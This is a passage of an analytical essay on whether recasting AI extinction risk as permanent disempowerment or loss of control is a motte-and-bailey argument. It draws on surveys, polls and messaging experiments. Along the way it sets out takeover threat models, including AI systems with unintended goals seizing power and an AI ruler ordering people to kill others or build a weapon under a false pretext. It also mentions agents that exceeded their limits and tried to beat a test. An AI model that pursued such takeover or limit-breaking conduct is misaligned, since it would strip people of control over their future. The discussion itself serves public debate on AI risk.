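The guest suspects a move that the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named after the motte-and-bailey castle. Such a castle had a stone tower on a mound (the motte) surrounded by pleasant land (the bailey). People wanted to live in the bailey but could not hold it against a serious attack, so they retreated to the dark, damp motte until the attackers gave up, and then moved back. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, Shackel accuses some philosophers of treating their doctrines the same way. They make an exciting claim that they can barely defend, fall back on a dull claim that is easy to defend when a critic presses them, and return to the exciting one once the critic has gone.

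One of his examples is the claim that reality is socially constructed, which suggests that no world exists independently of us. When the physicist Alan Sokal ridiculed this idea, the literary scholar Stanley Fish replied that the world is real and that people construct only the vocabularies in which they describe it. Hardly anyone would deny that claim or find it exciting. The blogger Scott Alexander helped popularize Shackel's term and explained it again in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014).

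In the argument about AI, extinction would be the bailey and permanent loss of control the motte. People ought to give up a claim when a critic shows that it is weak, so falling back to the motte is not dishonest in itself. But it would be dishonest for the host to defend only loss of control to this guest and then go back to telling the next one, on the same evidence, that everyone was going to die.

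Someone who restates the risk as disempowerment has to argue for permanent loss of control, whether or not people survive it. If he instead predicts that people will survive under AI rule, he also needs reasons to think that AI systems would spare them.

Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, AI researchers who wrote the 2023 essay with Richards and Agüera y Arcas, say they have seen people change the subject in this way. Lajoie said in an interview that when he explains why extinction does not worry him much, people typically bring up lesser risks and imply that he has denied them, which he has not. Sridhar described a different switch, in which someone begins by arguing about an AI system with its own goals and later argues about a human organization that uses powerful AI. Both preferred the term "rogue AI takeover" to "existential risk" because its meaning would be harder to stretch.

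The Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND drew a similar complaint. A commenter objected that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction, and that bringing in loss of control "moves the goalpost". This objection is only partly fair. The Observatory treated loss of control as a step toward extinction, arguing that an AI system that already ruled people could order some of them to kill the rest, or have a small group build a weapon under a false pretext. Convincing or not, that is still an argument about extinction. But the Observatory also found it "hardly comforting" that RAND had dismissed nuclear winter only because it was unlikely to kill everyone. The objection is fair on this point, because RAND had not tried to reassure readers about disasters that people survive.

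Skeptics sometimes direct the motte-and-bailey charge at a whole movement, although its members disagree. Yudkowsky expects everyone to die after an AI takeover, while Greenblatt puts the chance at about 25%. Greenblatt never made Yudkowsky's claim, so he is not retreating from it. Shackel has since clarified that a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of claims, not a single bad argument, so critics can fault people who share a doctrine even if different members defend different parts of it. That criticism would not apply to Greenblatt, but it would apply to a campaigner who answered doubts about extinction by pointing to Greenblatt's more cautious case and then kept saying that everyone would die.

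### The defenders' charge

In *Levels of Doom*, Vladimir Nesov makes the opposite complaint, that an objection to the risk of extinction tends to miss the point unless it also works against disempowerment. He separates both outcomes from what he calls eutopia, a future in which people have the resources and freedom to become as capable as they like. Yudkowsky presents his arguments as reasons to expect extinction, but Nesov thinks many of them would still hold if AI systems cared just enough about people to preserve them in some form.

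*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) outlines the argument for AI risk. The first step is that superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed. Grace gives three reasons to expect this, none of which depends on how many people live on remote islands: goal-directed systems would be economically useful, training might produce them by accident, and systems that pursue goals weakly may come to pursue them more strongly.

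Nesov argues that objections to the claim that AI could cause extinction miss the point only if disempowerment is a problem of similar importance. He also criticizes people who fear only extinction but speak of "existential risk" because the broader term is easier to defend. Their listeners may decide that disempowerment sounds tolerable, or that they are already disempowered. Nesov therefore thinks that people who campaign to stop AI from killing everyone should keep their message focused on that danger. He finds the same fault in enthusiasts who want superintelligence for its own sake but defend it as a source of abundance.

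Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* offers some evidence that skeptics who dismiss extinction do not all dismiss other risks from AI. Rethink Priorities asked Americans about a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In an earlier survey, 59% had agreed with it. Among the reasons for disagreeing, 23.4% of respondents rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and some of them added that it might be dangerous in other ways. Only 8.8% said that people would keep AI under control, but the statement mentioned only extinction, which gave respondents little reason to bring up control.

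### Who claimed what, and when?

The broader claim is much older than the criticism, which suggests that defenders didn't invent it to escape that criticism. *Facing AI extinction* (2023) quotes Alan Turing, who died in 1954, warning that we should expect "machines to take control". Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk already included outcomes that people survive. Carlsmith's 2021 argument was about permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts asked about extinction and disempowerment together in its 2022 survey.

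Extinction became the public message in the spring of 2023. According to *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't*, interest in existential risk grew rapidly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. That same month, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a shutdown of AI development. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a statement signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis, among others. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The Noema essay by Richards and his colleagues responded to this statement, so it was reasonable for them to discuss extinction.

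Hinton and Bengio also helped to write *Managing AI risks in an era of rapid progress*. In a passage quoted in *On the origin of Earth’s Universal BioConsciousness*, it warns that people may "irreversibly lose control" of AI systems, and that this could end in "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity". The two scientists have therefore endorsed both this broad claim and the narrower one in the one-sentence statement. Someone who had read only that statement might think they had changed their minds when they talked about control.

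Since then, the emphasis has shifted back and forth between extinction and loss of control. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they argued for that claim literally. A month later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organized the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a halt to the development of AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. AINews' *Global Coalition Calls for Ban on “Superintelligent” AI Amid Rising Public Anxiety* lists the harms the statement named, from lost jobs and freedoms to concentrated power and, at the extreme, extinction. But *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) emphasized in its headline that the technology could surpass human control. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report also assessed whether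 AI could cause loss of control. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone brought extinction back into the news.

This history shows that defenders didn't invent disempowerment as a fallback position, but it doesn't show that they kept it separate from extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 AI Impacts survey, blurs the two. The survey question covered both extinction and severe disempowerment, yet the section with the answers has the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" and the caption above the results calls them estimates of the probability that AI causes extinction. A researcher who feared only disempowerment would appear under that caption as someone who fears extinction.

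"Loss of control" can be just as ambiguous. In the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of its survey, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili refers to recent cybersecurity incidents "involving loss of control of frontier models". The phrase reasonably describes some AI agents that exceeded their limits for a while. But someone who cited those incidents to show that people have begun to lose control of their future would be using a small, true claim in place of a large one that needs much more evidence. Shackel calls a sentence that works this way a Troll's Truism. Restating extinction as loss of control therefore replaces one motte and bailey with another unless the speaker says how much control people would lose, and for how long.

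### A test for a fair restatement

A restatement answers the objection without changing the subject if it meets four conditions:

1. The premises stay the same.
2. The speaker states the weaker conclusion openly.
3. The speaker gives up the stronger conclusion or defends it separately.
4. The weaker conclusion is enough to justify any policy the speaker demands.

The first condition is easy to break without noticing. Suppose the host has argued that AI systems with unintended goals will seize power. If he now says that people will lose control because employers and governments stop needing them, he has switched from arguing for AI takeover to arguing for gradual disempowerment. The new argument may be better, but it has different premises, and the guest is entitled to start again. Sridhar's example fails for a similar reason, because a human organization with powerful AI raises different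 questions from an AI system with its own goals.

Under the third condition, the host may still think that a loss of control would have a one in four chance of killing everyone. But he has to say so and give reasons for that estimate, instead of relying on the case for loss of control.

A policy may be worth adopting to prevent extinction but not to prevent something milder. Imagine a ban that would remove a 10% chance of permanent loss of control but cause harm as bad as a 2% chance of extinction. If half of all losses of control ended in extinction, the ban would prevent a 5% chance of extinction and would be worth adopting. If everyone would survive, the ban is worth adopting only for someone who thinks disempowerment is at least a fifth as bad as extinction, since 10% × 1/5 = 2%. Someone who concedes that people would survive but still demands the ban has to argue that disempowerment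 is at least that bad.

A weaker demand can be justified without claiming that AI could cause extinction. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than people until they can show that they can control it (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The case for that rule does not depend on AI killing anyone. Richards, however, would have accepted a statement that researchers need to consider extinction from AI. He objected to making it a global priority, so changing "extinction" to "loss of control" would not have persuaded him.

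Nesov's restatement of Yudkowsky's argument does well on this test. He keeps the earlier steps and changes only the assumption that AI systems would care too little about people to preserve them. He states the new conclusion openly, "disempowerment or worse", and treats extinction as a further prediction that follows from Yudkowsky's models. He makes no policy demand there, so the fourth condition does not apply. But anyone who used his version to call for a ban would have to persuade readers who think a comfortable life under AI rule would be fine, and Nesov accepts that such readers exist.

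In March 2026, an event at Harvard University about Yudkowsky and Soares's book included a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. The organizers gave the audience the same survey before and after, and matched the answers of 89 people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median probability they gave to extinction or severe disempowerment, if nobody restrains AI development, rose from 50% to 70%. The book makes the narrower claim that everyone would die. Someone who left convinced that AI would take over, but not that it would kill everyone, could have answered 70%.

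The organizers meet the second condition, because they asked about the wider outcome in plain words. Whether they meet the third depends on how people use the number. Someone could fairly report that the audience came to expect extinction or disempowerment, but not that the book had persuaded them that everyone would die. The share who called the risk a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but nobody asked which outcome they had in mind, so we can't tell whether the fourth condition is met. The audience had also chosen to come. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

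### Which objections are left?

A restatement that passes the test is still open to any objections that apply to the new conclusion. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* raises two about forecasting. It argues that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy, and that estimates of extinction risk should start from zero because humanity has never gone extinct.

| Objection to extinction | After restating the risk as permanent disempowerment | Reason |
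|---|---|---|
| People are too scattered to kill | Removed | AI systems could rule people without killing them |
| A few thousand survivors could restart the species | Removed | A larger population would not by itself regain control |
| It has never happened before | Changed | No AI system has ever ruled humanity, but whole peoples have lost control to other people |
| Sufficiently capable AI is a long way off | Unchanged | Taking control would also require very capable AI |
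| Long chains of reasoning are unreliable | Mostly unchanged | The restated argument loses only its last step |
| People will notice the danger and stop it | Unchanged | Stopping a loss of control would prevent both outcomes |
| Nobody can forecast so far ahead | Unchanged | The forecast covers the same years |
| People could eventually regain control | New | Nobody needs to ask this about extinction |
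| Life under AI rule might not be bad | New | Few people would say this about the death of everyone |
| Most people have little control already | New | The same people are at least alive |

Dropping the last step helps the host more if that step was weak. If the first five steps are 59% likely together and the sixth is 90% likely, dropping the sixth raises the probability of his conclusion only from 53% to 59%. If the sixth is 25% likely, dropping it raises the probability from 15% to 59%. But the restatement doesn't answer a guest who thought that capable AI was centuries away, and she would be right to complain if the host treated it as an answer.

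The last three rows are work for the host, and the guest has not lost the argument by asking him to do it.

### Do people find loss of control easier to believe?

Two polls, one about losing control of AI and one about extinction, produced results 57 points apart, but this gap is almost no evidence of how differently people see the two outcomes, because the questions were so different. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken about two weeks earlier, in which only 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. People who think a risk has a 5% chance of happening can call it serious, but they would have to answer "unlikely" to the second question. The first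 question also mentioned Congress and was worded as a statement to agree with. In the 2025 YouGov survey, which covered both outcomes with the same people, the gap was only ten points.

An experiment could do better by assigning people at random to different messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages at random and chose the most and least compelling. Jobs did best overall and existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

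None of the six themes was loss of control. The method also ranks messages against one another, so a low score does not mean that people disbelieved the message. They may have found it plausible and still felt more inclined to sign a petition about jobs. The researchers were more interested in persuasion than belief because they work for organizations that want to mobilize the public.

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages fail partly because people avoid thinking about death. If so, a better experiment might find that a message about losing control works better if everyone survives in it. They also think people underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but those two problems would affect both messages. The test did not separate the three explanations. Still, its result fits poorly with the motte-and-bailey charge,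 because the bailey is supposed to be the attractive position, and campaigners who want public support would gain little from returning to the message that works worst.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), a larger study, reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, reports that the catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but that people remained much more worried about present problems such as bias and job losses. This is evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public, though it does not cover politicians, whom Richards was also worried about. The published summary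 describes only one catastrophic condition, so it does not compare responses to dying with responses to losing control.

In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about each of 16 issues, which included superintelligence and handing over more and more control to AI, but not extinction. On average, they were at least "somewhat concerned" about every issue except the suffering of AI systems. Another experiment, with 1,200 Americans, varied the emotional tone of a message. A fearful message raised people's sense of existential risk most, while a hopeful one increased support for regulation most.

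The firm Engagious came closer to studying implausibility. In July and August 2026 it ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In the second round, researchers replaced the warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this had a sizable effect and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering.

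This suggests that a real incident can do more than a change of wording to make the risk seem plausible. But the researchers also changed other things between the rounds. For instance, the second script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. A few focus groups also cannot show how the wider public would react. And the agents in the story were mainly trying to beat a test, so participants may have become more willing to believe in extinction than the story justified.

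None of these studies isolates the difference between "extinction" and "loss of control". To do that, researchers would have to give everyone the same argument and change only the last sentence, telling one group that everyone would die and another that people would survive but never regain control. They would also have to ask readers what they took that sentence to mean. A campaigner who talks to American voters about AI reports that many hear "loss of control" as a complaint about companies and governments using AI in ways ordinary people cannot influence. Someone who reads it that way might find it believable without having considered an AI takeover.
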